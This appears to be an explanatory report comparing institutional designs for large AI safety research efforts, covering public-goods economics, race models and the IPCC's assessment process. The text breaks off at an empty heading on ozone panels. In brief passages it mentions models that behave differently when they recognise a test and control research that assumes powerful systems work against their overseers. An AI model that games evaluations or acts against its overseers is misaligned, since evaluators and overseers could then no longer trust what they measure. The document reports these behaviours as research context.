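# Institutional models for large coordinated AI safety research

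## Kinds of large research effort, and what AI safety research needs

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, including tests of what they can do. In recent years governments, scientists and companies have proposed organising this work on a much larger scale, usually by copying a body from another field: CERN, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or Gavi. These bodies have little in common beyond their size. CERN runs a physics laboratory, the IPCC writes climate assessments for governments, and Gavi mostly pays for vaccines. Whether any of them is a good model depends on what safety research needs, and on whether it has the conditions that their founders could take for granted.

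### The research and where it happens

Most AI safety research falls under four headings. Evaluation measures what a model can do and how it behaves. Alignment training adjusts a model so that it does what its developers and users intend. Interpretability studies the computations inside a model to explain its outputs. Safeguards are barriers against harmful use. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) places them in training, in the product (filters that catch harmful outputs, for example) and after release, when developers monitor how people use the system. Researchers often study frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

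Much of this research happens inside the companies that build such models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic alone, but estimates that safety staff make up less than 5% of the workforce at each of the five large companies it compares. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that company papers are cited far more on average than academic papers on generative AI. Governments also run AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test advanced models and research their risks. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the research literature, drew on 35 laboratories, including non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research and academic groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

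Nobody has a firm count of AI safety researchers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there are about 600 full-time technical researchers, twice its author's figure for 2022, but the author acknowledges that the search missed some organisations. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on one activity alone, the repeated adjustment of models through training on feedback, which most large developers do routinely. The two figures are consistent only if the first excludes most of the companies' training staff. The total therefore depends heavily on whether safety research includes ordinary product work that makes a model better behaved.

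### Six organisational forms

An expert panel, such as the IPCC for climate, assesses existing research for governments and does little or no research itself. A shared facility is a laboratory or instrument that several states or institutions pay for and use together. CERN's accelerators are the standard example. In a distributed consortium, separate laboratories divide one task under common rules, as those in the Human Genome Project did to sequence human DNA. A pooled fund collects money from several sponsors and grants it through one process. The Human Frontier Science Program funds international teams in the life sciences this way.

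The ARPA model is named after the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, which the United States Defense Department founded in 1958. The agency has no laboratories. It hires programme managers for a few years each, and a manager who persuades the director that a technical goal is worth pursuing receives a budget, invites proposals and signs contracts with several teams in universities and firms. If a team misses the milestones in its contract, the manager can end its funding early without the agreement of a committee of peers.

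In a public-private partnership, governments and companies, often with foundations, contract to commit money and technology to a common purpose. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the example of Gavi, which funds innovation and negotiates bulk purchases from drug companies for low-income countries.

The table gives the usual terms of each form; individual bodies depart from them.

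| Form | Who pays | Who decides the agenda | Who owns the results | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Governments; authors often work unpaid | Governments set the scope, scientists write | The panel or its host, which publishes them | It stops sending delegates and money |
| Shared facility | Member states, on an agreed scale | A council of members, on scientists' advice | Users publish; the facility licenses its inventions | It gives formal notice and leaves the equipment behind |
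| Distributed consortium | Each laboratory's own sponsor | Laboratories and sponsors, by agreement | Common rules decide, often in favour of open release | It stops work, and others take over its part |
| Pooled fund | Several sponsors | A board sets themes, researchers propose projects | Usually the researchers or their employers | It declines to pay into the next round |
| ARPA-model agency | One government | The programme manager | Contractors usually keep patents, the state a right of use | There are no members; the government can cut the budget |
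| Public-private partnership | Governments, companies, foundations | A joint board | The contract divides the rights | It lets its contract or pledge expire |

Bodies of the same form can differ in who controls the text of their reports. The IPCC's government delegates review its key documents line by line before approving them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, but its writing team had full discretion over the content. The British Crown owns that report and licenses it openly.

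The last column is often given too little attention. A sponsor who quits a pooled fund costs the others one year's contribution, but if a sponsor quits a half-built accelerator, the others are left with an unfinished machine and a larger bill. This is why shared facilities tend to be based on treaties, and why those treaties take so long to negotiate.

### What the research needs

Safety research has five main inputs: people, compute, model access, secure premises and an agreed agenda. Money alone does not secure all of them.

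Researchers are scarce, and where they work matters. Ho and colleagues worry that a new institution would draw researchers away from AI developers, where they can closely observe how engineers build the systems, and suggest dual appointments as one remedy. Compute, the computing power used to train, run and study models, is scarce for a different reason. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects whose owners can exclude others, and that a handful of firms dominate key steps in making them. A new institute therefore competes with developers for the same hardware.

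Secure premises matter because researchers who can see inside a model could leak what they find. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists on-site reading rooms, personnel screening and automatically expiring accounts as precautions from other industries.

An agreed agenda may be the hardest input to supply. According to Arb Research's catalogue, the case for improving models through repeated rounds of training depends on assuming, among other things, that progress will be fairly smooth and that models will find deception hard without practice. Researchers in "control" instead assume that early powerful systems are actively working against their overseers, and they design procedures for getting useful work out of such systems anyway. A pooled fund can pay for both lines of work, but a consortium that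 has to divide a single task among its members needs that task defined before it can begin.

Model access, which means what an outside researcher may do with a model, comes in degrees. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three:

- Black-box access lets the researcher send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, or query a version without training to refuse harmful requests.
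- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, and may include permission to train the model further on the researcher's own data.
- White-box access opens all the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text) and the gradients (which show how a small change in one of the model's numbers would alter the result), and lets the researcher retrain the model towards an objective of their choosing.

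*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to source code, training data and the company's own test results. This is separate from how much of the model's internals one can inspect.

How much access a researcher needs depends on the task. To test whether a model will help a beginner plan a cyberattack, a researcher can send it requests, repeating each one many times and varying the wording, and grade the answers. Queries suffice for this, as Ho and colleagues note, so the model can stay on the company's servers. But no sample of queries covers everything a user might type, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Such tests are therefore much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one.

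Now suppose she wants to know whether the model carries an internal marker for statements it represents as false. She records activations while the model processes thousands of true and false sentences, looks for a pattern that separates the two groups, then alters that pattern and checks whether the answers change. This work depends on the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so companies guard them closely. She doesn't need her own copy, though. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that return some internal data while the weights stay with the developer, but they warn that this level of access could let a determined user reconstruct parts of the model. Ho and colleagues think interpretability research can often use older, less sensitive models instead of the newest ones, and a university can study a model whose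 weights are public without asking permission.

The main difficulty in studying the newest models is getting permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion, and cites the British and American institutes' tests before release as examples of deeper access. Time is also short. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025.

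### Five questions for comparing designs

A design that worked in one field carries assumptions about that field with it. Five questions bring them into the open.

Large research efforts differ in who controls the object of study. CERN owns its accelerators, and no company owns the climate. Where a third party controls the object, the institution needs that party's consent before it can do anything, so its founders have to include a way of obtaining consent in its design. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The differences those works emphasize include the dominance of private industry in AI, since states controlled nuclear technology almost from the start.

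Research institutions need to suit the speed at which their object of study changes. An international laboratory can take a decade to negotiate and build. Charnock and colleagues caution that an AI model may change so much during a 20-day test that the released version is no longer the one the evaluators saw. Designs suited to slowly changing objects may still work for AI safety research, but they need some way to redirect staff and money between budget rounds.

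Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both protective ends and harmful or competitive ones. If results are harmless, publishing them openly settles who owns them. But a full report on a dangerous-capability test may contain details about pathogens or weak points in a company's safeguards, in which case somebody must decide who can read it. The competitive side is less obvious. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, in which investing in safety can increase total risk because it encourages the racers to deploy immature systems sooner.

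How much a sponsor can delegate depends on whether anyone can measure progress. Funders of genome sequencing can count finished stretches of DNA, so they can split a genome among laboratories, compare their output and stop funding the slow ones. An ARPA manager's milestones also depend on measurable progress. Safety research has many benchmarks but no comparable measure of progress. If a model behaves badly less often in tests, it might be safer, or it might have become better at recognising tests.

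The final question is whether sponsors gain by going alone. If the richest member can afford the work and profits from keeping the results, the pool loses the member it needs most. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal evaluations on each other's models, but only on publicly released ones. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) counts that limit as a shortfall. Rivals evidently will share some things, but it is reasonable to suspect that they start with what they lose least by sharing.

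A large telescope shows how the five questions work together. Nobody controls the sky, so astronomers need no one's consent to study it. Most of what they study will hardly change while the telescope is being built. A catalogue of distant galaxies has no military use, although some of the optics do. Engineers can specify in advance how faint an object the telescope should detect, and then test whether it does. Few countries have both the money and a high, dry site, so a sponsor who builds alone usually gets a smaller telescope. All five answers favour a shared facility, with observing time divided roughly according to contributions. The first three answers are different for a frontier model: a company controls it, it may be obsolete before the facility is finished, and knowledge of how it fails is useful to attackers.

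### What different kinds of evidence can show

People argue for these designs from history, theory and observation of the organizations now working on AI, often without distinguishing between the three.

History can show that a design was possible, and sometimes the conditions under which it lasted or failed. Hatz lists the standard cautions that history cannot show what would have happened otherwise, that a famous episode is a sample of one, and that the surviving record may be biased. Hatz still defends comparing unlike fields because it supplies concepts, warns of failures and makes ambitious proposals respectable. The first two benefits add to knowledge, but the third is political, since making a proposal easier to discuss does not make it more likely to work.

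Theoretical work, by contrast, starts from assumptions and derives their consequences. The race model that Hatz describes shows that safety spending can backfire if competitors respond to it in a certain way. The model cannot show whether real companies respond that way, and a different assumption about their behaviour may reverse the result.

Observation is the most direct of the three but, for AI, the most limited. The government institutes date only from 2023, and much of what outsiders know about their access to models comes from documents that the companies chose to publish. A week of access in 2025 is good evidence of what one developer granted voluntarily under commercial pressure, but weak evidence of what it would grant under a law or to an institution that had something to offer in return.

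## Economic arguments for and against pooling safety research

The economic case for pooling starts from the idea of a public good, something that anyone can use without depleting it and that its supplier cannot easily stop others from using. A published method for detecting deception in a model is one example. Ten developers can use it as easily as one, and whoever paid for it cannot charge the other nine, so each would rather let someone else pay. A national government can get around this problem by taxing everyone and funding the work itself, but no government can tax the world. The economist Scott Barrett, writing in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), concludes that countries will usually supply too little of global public goods, though the shortfall varies greatly between goods.

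The public-goods argument applies to only part of safety research. Customers pay for models that follow instructions, so developers have commercial reasons to work on that. A safeguard that a company keeps secret is not a public good. Underinvestment should be largest where the benefit goes to people who buy nothing from the developer, as with protection against an engineered pandemic, or where a finding helps competitors as much as the company that paid for it. A pooled programme that funds commercially useful research would mostly pay for work that companies would have done anyway.

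### Finding a method and applying it

Barrett sorts global public goods by how the efforts of different countries combine. A "single best effort" good depends on the most successful effort, so one mission that deflects an asteroid is enough for everyone. An "aggregate effort" good depends on the total, so avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide in Chile helps as much as avoiding one in Norway. A "weakest link" good depends on whoever does least, because a disease that survives in one country can spread again to all the others.

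Polio involves both extremes. An American charity, the March of Dimes, paid for the research behind both of the main vaccines, which the whole world could then use. But eradicating the disease requires every country to stop its transmission.

Safety research seems to include both single best efforts, where one success is enough for everyone, and aggregate efforts, where contributions add up. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to stop models from deceiving their users, others can copy it. AI Impacts (2016) therefore classed the technical problems of AI safety as a single best effort, like asteroid defence, and expected governments to make a substantial attempt at them. That forecast assumed that governments were leading AI development and were not racing each other. Even without a race, best efforts can be underfunded because leaders would rather let another country pay if it can afford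 to, as Jonathan Anomaly points out in his 2009 review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*. Some safety work is closer to an aggregate effort, such as searching a model for flaws, where each additional tester may find something that the rest missed.

Getting every developer to apply a safety method is a weakest-link problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for everyone. Publicly released models make this worse. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, observe that developers who fix a flaw in such a model cannot make users install the fix, and that malicious users have a reason not to. The weakest-link description is a little too strict, since a small firm with a weak model can skip a safeguard without endangering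 the world. It applies to actors able to build or run dangerous systems, and there will be more of them as the necessary computing gets cheaper.

Whether the weakest links adopt a method depends largely on what they have to give up to use it. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a very powerful AI system, so a state that solves the problem has reason to share the solution and others have reason to use it. Their precedent is the permissive action link, a device that hinders unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States gave the Soviet Union information about these devices during the Cold War, and using them presumably took little away from Soviet military strength. Others have less reason to adopt a safeguard that slows a model down or makes it refuse profitable requests. Regulation or a treaty has to require such a safeguard, and a research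 body has no power to impose either. It can, however, find safeguards that sacrifice less performance or revenue, which makes any such requirement easier to accept.

### Two states and one programme

Suppose states A and B each value the results of a safety programme at $8 billion, and the programme costs $10 billion. If both pay, they split the cost. If only one pays, it bears the whole cost and the other still gets the results. The table gives each state's net gain in billions of dollars, with A's first.

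| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 3, 3 | −2, 8 |
| **A does not pay** | 8, −2 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to pay, A gains 3 by paying and 8 by staying out. If A expects B to stay out, A loses 2 by paying and nothing by staying out. A therefore stays out whatever it expects B to do, and B does the same. The programme never starts, and the two together miss out on a gain of 6.

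A promise to share costs helps only if it is conditional. Under an agreement in which each state owes $5 billion if and only if the other also signs, state A can no longer gain $8 billion without paying, because the programme won't go ahead without its signature. It gains $3 billion by signing and nothing by refusing. Barrett describes the same arrangement for the United States and Canada, which share the Great Lakes. In his example, an agreement to cut pollution takes effect only when both countries ratify it, and each complies only as long as the other does.

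This works if the threat to cancel is believable. If A valued the results at $12 billion, it would gain by paying for everything itself, and B, knowing this, could contribute nothing. Larger groups have a similar problem. Suppose five states each value the same programme at $4 billion and pay $2 billion apiece. If one leaves, the other four still gain by paying $2.5 billion each, so they carry on and the one that left gets the results for free. A second can leave in the same way, so three states end up paying for a programme that benefits all five. The threat to cancel then becomes believable, because if a third state left, the remaining two would have to pay $5 billion each for something worth $4 billion to them.

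The threat also weakens over time. Once A and B have spent half the money, either would rather pay the remaining $5 billion alone than lose results worth $8 billion, so each can hope that the other will pay it.

Barrett thinks that CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment, would probably not have been worth building for any one country. Safety research needs no single machine on that scale, so a rich state could start alone. The case for pooling it therefore rests more on access, expertise and trust in the results than on sharing costs that no country could afford alone. Joint projects can also struggle to raise money even when their returns are high. International aid for smallpox eradication totalled about $98 million, and the world gained about $1.35 billion a year, from which Barrett calculates a benefit-cost ratio of 459 to 1. Voluntary contributions were still meagre, and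 the campaign nearly failed.

### Parallel research paths

A large programme can also back several approaches at once. Richard Nelson, an economist who had worked on Air Force research at the RAND Corporation, made the classic argument for this in 1961. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which the builders know whether the design is good or poor. A good design, which has a 40% chance, needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. A second prototype adds $10 million at the start, but the chance that both are poor is only 36%, so the expected total falls to $88 million and 50.8 months. If each month of delay costs a further $1 million, three prototypes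 are best.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. Building up to three in sequence, and stopping at the first good one, costs only $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. Parallel work therefore mainly saves time. It suits AI safety if dangerous systems may arrive before researchers could try the approaches in turn, but less so if researchers learn from each failure where to look next. Scherer also finds that the best number of paths rises with the value of success and, in general, with the uncertainty of each attempt. A company seeking profit will usually try too few when society gains more from a result than its inventor can capture, which is the public goods problem again.

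If each of k independent approaches has the same chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the middle column of the table, p is 5%. In the last column, each approach still has a 5% chance overall, but all of them rely on one premise, such as that a model's internal activity reveals its intentions. The premise has an even chance of being true. Each approach has a 10% chance of success if the premise is true and no chance if it is false.

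| Approaches | Independent | One shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |

If all the approaches share a premise, adding more cannot raise the chance of success above 50%. Once there are twenty, another that shares the premise adds about 0.6 percentage points, while one that rests on a different premise and has a 5% chance of success adds 2.8. Scherer notes that attempts may fail together when a single organisation runs all of them and favours certain broad approaches. A pooled programme with one agenda runs this risk, especially in a field whose researchers disagree about basic assumptions.

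The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, is the usual illustration, and in 2023 Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. In May 1942 the committee of the project's scientific leaders had four ways to produce material for a bomb. Three separated the rare fissile form of uranium from the common one, using gaseous diffusion, centrifuges or electromagnetism, and the fourth made plutonium in a reactor. According to Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project*, the committee could not pick a front-runner and recommended pushing all four as fast as possible. Money was plentiful, and the outcome of the war might depend on the result.

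Later that year a committee considered pursuing only the electromagnetic method, but *The Manhattan Project* records that its members were talked out of it. In November the project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge and took the other three methods to full scale without pilot plants. Scherer points out that the centrifuge had been among the favourites less than a year earlier. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so an early choice could easily have been wrong.

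Some of the routes turned out to be complementary. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes* describes how engineers added a plant that used thermal diffusion, a fifth method, to supply enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant. The formula includes only outright successes, so it understates the value of approaches that can be combined. Imperfect safeguards may also combine this way, if one catches what another misses.

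The atomic bomb's designers could measure how much fissile material each plant produced, but safety researchers have no comparable measure of success. If a worthless safety method has a 5% chance of passing the available tests, and results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty worthless methods passes. Trying more approaches therefore produces more false successes unless the tests also improve.

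### Talent, displacement and capabilities

Critics of pooling doubt that extra money would improve safety much. Trained researchers are scarce, so in the short run a new institute would partly bid up salaries and move researchers between employers. If it hired 100 researchers and 70 came from developers' safety teams that did not replace them, the field would grow by 30. The field might even be worse off if those 70 had been more useful inside the companies. Over a longer period, secure funding can increase the supply of researchers by attracting students and scientists from other fields, though changing fields has its own drawbacks.

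Companies might also cut their own safety work. Barrett explains how this can happen with aggregate-effort goods, which depend on the total effort of all parties. If each additional unit is worth less than the last, then when one party supplies more, the others supply less. Suppose a developer wants ten units of testing before it releases a model. If a public institute provides four of them for free, the developer pays for only six. The model is no safer than before, and taxpayers have paid for testing that the company would otherwise have funded.

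Displacement is complete in this example because the developer regards the institute's tests as perfect substitutes for its own. Pooled research doesn't displace private research if no company would have funded it. A better testing method may lead developers to test more, since each hour of testing then finds more flaws. Regulators can also require companies to do a minimum amount of testing themselves, whatever the institute does. Theory can show when displacement happens, but its size has to be measured.

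A harder objection is that safety results can speed up the development of more capable systems. For example, safety researchers helped to develop training on human feedback, which also made chatbots far more useful to customers. Defenders of pooling can answer that developers had strong commercial reasons to find such techniques anyway, and that a public programme can choose work with less commercial value, such as tests for dangerous abilities. The programme can also restrict publication, but then fewer people benefit from the results, and broad benefit was the reason for funding them publicly.

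### Race models

In race models, safety research could succeed and still leave the world in more danger. The conditions for this differ between models because they are based on different assumptions about what the racers can choose.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its system will be safe. Each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit, and the fastest team wins. Suppose two teams know each other's capability, one leads by 0.2, and they are so hostile that each regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. The team that is behind takes no precautions, because a disaster would be no worse for it than losing. To stay ahead, the leader can choose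 a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the teams were less hostile, the leader could be more careful.

Reducing the speed lost to safety makes this race less dangerous. If a shared method halved the speed lost for each unit of safety, the leader could adopt a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall to 60%. This result assumes that some team always builds the system, which rules out the possibility that safety research could lead to a race that would not otherwise happen.

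Sharing safety research can raise the total risk of disaster when racing states are able to wait for the technology to mature. The model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe shows this danger, and a simpler example shows how it arises. Two equal states compete for a prize worth 100. If both wait, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of the prize, worth 50. A state that rushes while the other waits wins the prize unless disaster strikes, in which case nobody gets anything. At a 60% chance of disaster, rushing is worth 40, so a state that expects its rival to wait will wait too. If shared research then cuts the chance of disaster to 30%, rushing is worth 70, so both states rush and the total risk rises from zero to 30%.

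The result depends on fear of disaster having held both states back. Had each expected the other to rush from the start, both would have rushed at a 60% risk, and the same research would have halved that risk. The result also depends on how much the states mind a disaster. If a disaster meant a loss of 100 for each state on top of the lost prize, rushing at a 30% risk would be worth only 40, and both would keep waiting. Further progress helps as well. If the chance of disaster fell to 5%, both states would still rush, but with much less danger than at 30%. The model is therefore a warning about partial solutions that increase racers' confidence more than their safety. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage could lead even responsible actors to skimp on safety. Where that happens, safety research has less restraint to undermine.

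Joint research can also reveal how far each member has progressed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager modelled races in which the winner depends on chance as well as capability. They found that whether disclosure helps or harms depends on how strongly capability determines the outcome, so the earlier finding is not a general rule. A pool could avoid most of the problem by sharing methods but not the test results of its members' newest models.

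## History of expert panels on climate, ozone and biodiversity

An expert panel requires less of its sponsors than a joint research programme does, because members do not have to help fund large equipment such as an accelerator or show rivals how advanced their newest systems are. The IPCC's secretariat in Geneva employs only 15 people. These lighter requirements help to explain why proposals for international work on AI safety so often start with a panel, with the IPCC as the usual comparison.

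The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. Its three working groups of scientists assess the literature on the physical climate, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. Hannah Hughes, who has studied the IPCC since 2008, judges its success by the 1992 United Nations climate convention, for which its first report supplied a common scientific basis. She argues this in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), written for the planners of a similar panel on antimicrobial resistance.

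### One assessment from outline to approval

Governments commission a report and elect a bureau of about 40 experts to lead the work. A scoping meeting of officials, observer organisations and academics then drafts an outline, with chapter titles and a few points under each, and the member governments must approve it. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how governments use this step to define the report's mandate and scrutinise its terminology, so some disputes begin before the report is written.

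The IPCC then calls for authors. Most candidates apply through their government's "focal point", the official who deals with the IPCC, though observer organisations and the bureau can also nominate people. The bureau of each working group chooses from the CVs, seeking the expertise the outline requires and a balance of regions, sexes, and new and experienced authors. Governments approve the final list. Two senior authors lead each chapter, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The IPCC does not pay its authors.

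The authors then write successive drafts. Outside experts review the first, and experts and governments review the second. Authors have to answer each comment in writing, and review editors check that they have dealt with it properly.

IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary to express uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "virtually certain" above 99%. They separately rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. For example, the sixth assessment concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C (likely) or 2 to 5°C (very likely). A minister who reads only the first range can still see from the word "likely" that there is a fair chance the true value lies outside it.

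The last stage is the approval of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials and journalists read. Governments accept the chapters as a whole but approve the summary line by line, in a session that lasts for days. A sentence passes once no delegation objects. Authors attend and can refuse wording that the chapters do not support.

A dispute in 2013 shows how this works. Climate scientists had found that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, which implies a fixed "carbon budget" for any temperature limit. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions in the summary, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea moved through the IPCC. One objection was that a key figure covered only carbon dioxide. The chapter's authors had expected objections from the review comments and had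 prepared their text for them. The carbon budget stayed in, reportedly as the last part of the summary to be approved.

### Duration and the present deadlock

The IPCC's sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023 and fills about 8,000 pages (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026, *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*). It involved 782 authors, 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and almost 200,000 review comments, or some 250 comments per author (*Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*). The IPCC completed its six assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, so the interval between them has grown from five years to nine (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023, *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023*).

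The seventh assessment is under way without an agreed timetable, despite nearly three years of argument. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that governments failed for the sixth time to settle one at Addis Ababa in October 2026. They mainly disagree about whether all three working groups should publish before the "global stocktake" of late 2028, when governments review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement. Many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want them to, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want longer, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026) sets out the four schedules under discussion. The last report would appear in September 2028 under the fastest schedule and ten months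 later, in July 2029, under the slowest.

Those ten months matter because the stocktake falls between the two dates. Countries that want more time also have a respectable reason. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, told Reuters that a very quick process would not be inclusive, and *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) explains that scientists in poorer countries struggle to get leave for unpaid IPCC work or to publish their research in time for it to be included. A government that only wants to keep the findings out of the stocktake can make the same argument, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive a government has.

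In December 2026 governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off talks on the AR7 timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publishing by the end of 2028 would require a decision on the timetable before the end of 2026. If he is right, at least one report will now miss the stocktake.

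### What happens to the summary

Governments sometimes use the approval session to weaken the science, as many critics suspect. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests 'Watered Down' the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* gathers press accounts of the March 2023 session, where several countries lobbied to soften or remove passages on the environmental harm from fossil fuels and meat. According to those accounts, the countries often won changes that contradict the evidence.

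A study in *Science Advances* gives a milder picture, based on a systematic comparison of drafts and final versions of eight summaries from the 2007 and 2014 assessments. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reports that most were longer and clearer after government feedback, with more examples, although in a few glaring cases large chunks of politically sensitive material disappeared. Word counts and readability scores don't measure how important that material was, since a summary could gain ten helpful examples and lose the one paragraph that a finance ministry needed.

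Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, looked for a consistent slant in the summaries of all six IPCC assessments and in newspaper coverage. They matched claims in the summaries with claims in the longer Technical Summaries behind them, and newspaper claims with those in the summaries, then used language models to score about 114,000 pairs. Both the summary writers and the journalists favoured the more severe end of their source while staying inside the IPCC's accepted ranges, mostly by stressing the larger effects within a range.

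In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Roger Pielke, a political scientist and long-standing critic of the IPCC, reports that the shift from Technical Summary to policymakers' summary was between 4% and 13% of the largest upward shift the scale allowed, depending on the assessment. The scale runs from −2 to +2, so even 13% is an average of only about a quarter of a point. Pielke concludes that the study refutes an older claim that climate scientists understate the dangers. This does not follow, because that claim concerns how projections compare with the underlying evidence. A Technical Summary could be too cautious about the research, and the policymakers' summary could still stress the upper end of what the Technical Summary contains.

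The study also cannot show how much of the slant comes from governments, because lead authors write the draft that delegates then amend, and the comparison covers both steps together. It is a working paper, and Pielke notes that its data were not yet available when he wrote. Still, its finding is hard to reconcile with the view that government approval always makes a summary milder. Delegates may remove passages that blame particular industries, while authors, who want ministers to pay attention, lead with the larger impacts. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, doubt that the two groups are so separate. They argue that authors and governments of the same nationality have ties that can bias a report.

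### Errors and unequal participation

The IPCC's best-known error was a statement in its 2007 report that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, not from the government approval process, and it stayed in the chapter even though reviewers had queried the passage. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes how this mistake and the 2009 controversy over climate scientists' leaked emails led the IPCC to change its procedures.

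The United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, for an outside review. In its 2010 report, the council judged the assessment process successful overall but found that IPCC authors had not always responded properly to reviewers and had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence. It called for stronger oversight by review editors, clearer rules on using literature not published in journals, a conflict-of-interest policy, and an executive committee to act between plenary meetings, which the IPCC set up in 2011. A panel on AI would face the problem of unreviewed sources daily, since much of what it needs to know appears first in company reports and preprints that nobody independent has checked.

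Hughes draws two lessons for the antimicrobial resistance panel. The first is that the people who will have to act on the findings should help produce them. Officials who comment on drafts and argue over sentences learn the subject and come to regard the result as partly their own, which makes it awkward to reject later. The drawback, in the IPCC's case, is that climate politics now enters every part of its work.

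Her second lesson is that access does not guarantee participation. About 120 governments attend the plenary sessions, but only around 40 take an active part in decisions. A trust fund pays for delegates from developing countries to travel, but some have to leave before the end when sessions overrun. Only half of developing countries' focal points nominated any authors for the 2007 assessment, compared with more than 90% in developed countries. This matters because many developing countries have no national climate assessment and depend on the IPCC's.

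The first lesson is awkward to apply to AI. Governments would act on some findings, but the companies that train frontier models would have to act on most of them, and they also hold the best evidence. Hughes's reasoning implies that these companies should help write the report, but people who worry about the panel's independence would want to prevent that. Industry participation has already caused concern at the IPCC, which let business and environmental groups speak during line-by-line approval until 1995. The panel curtailed the practice after observers saw a US industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in what looked like an attempt to delay the session.

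### The ozone panels and industry experts

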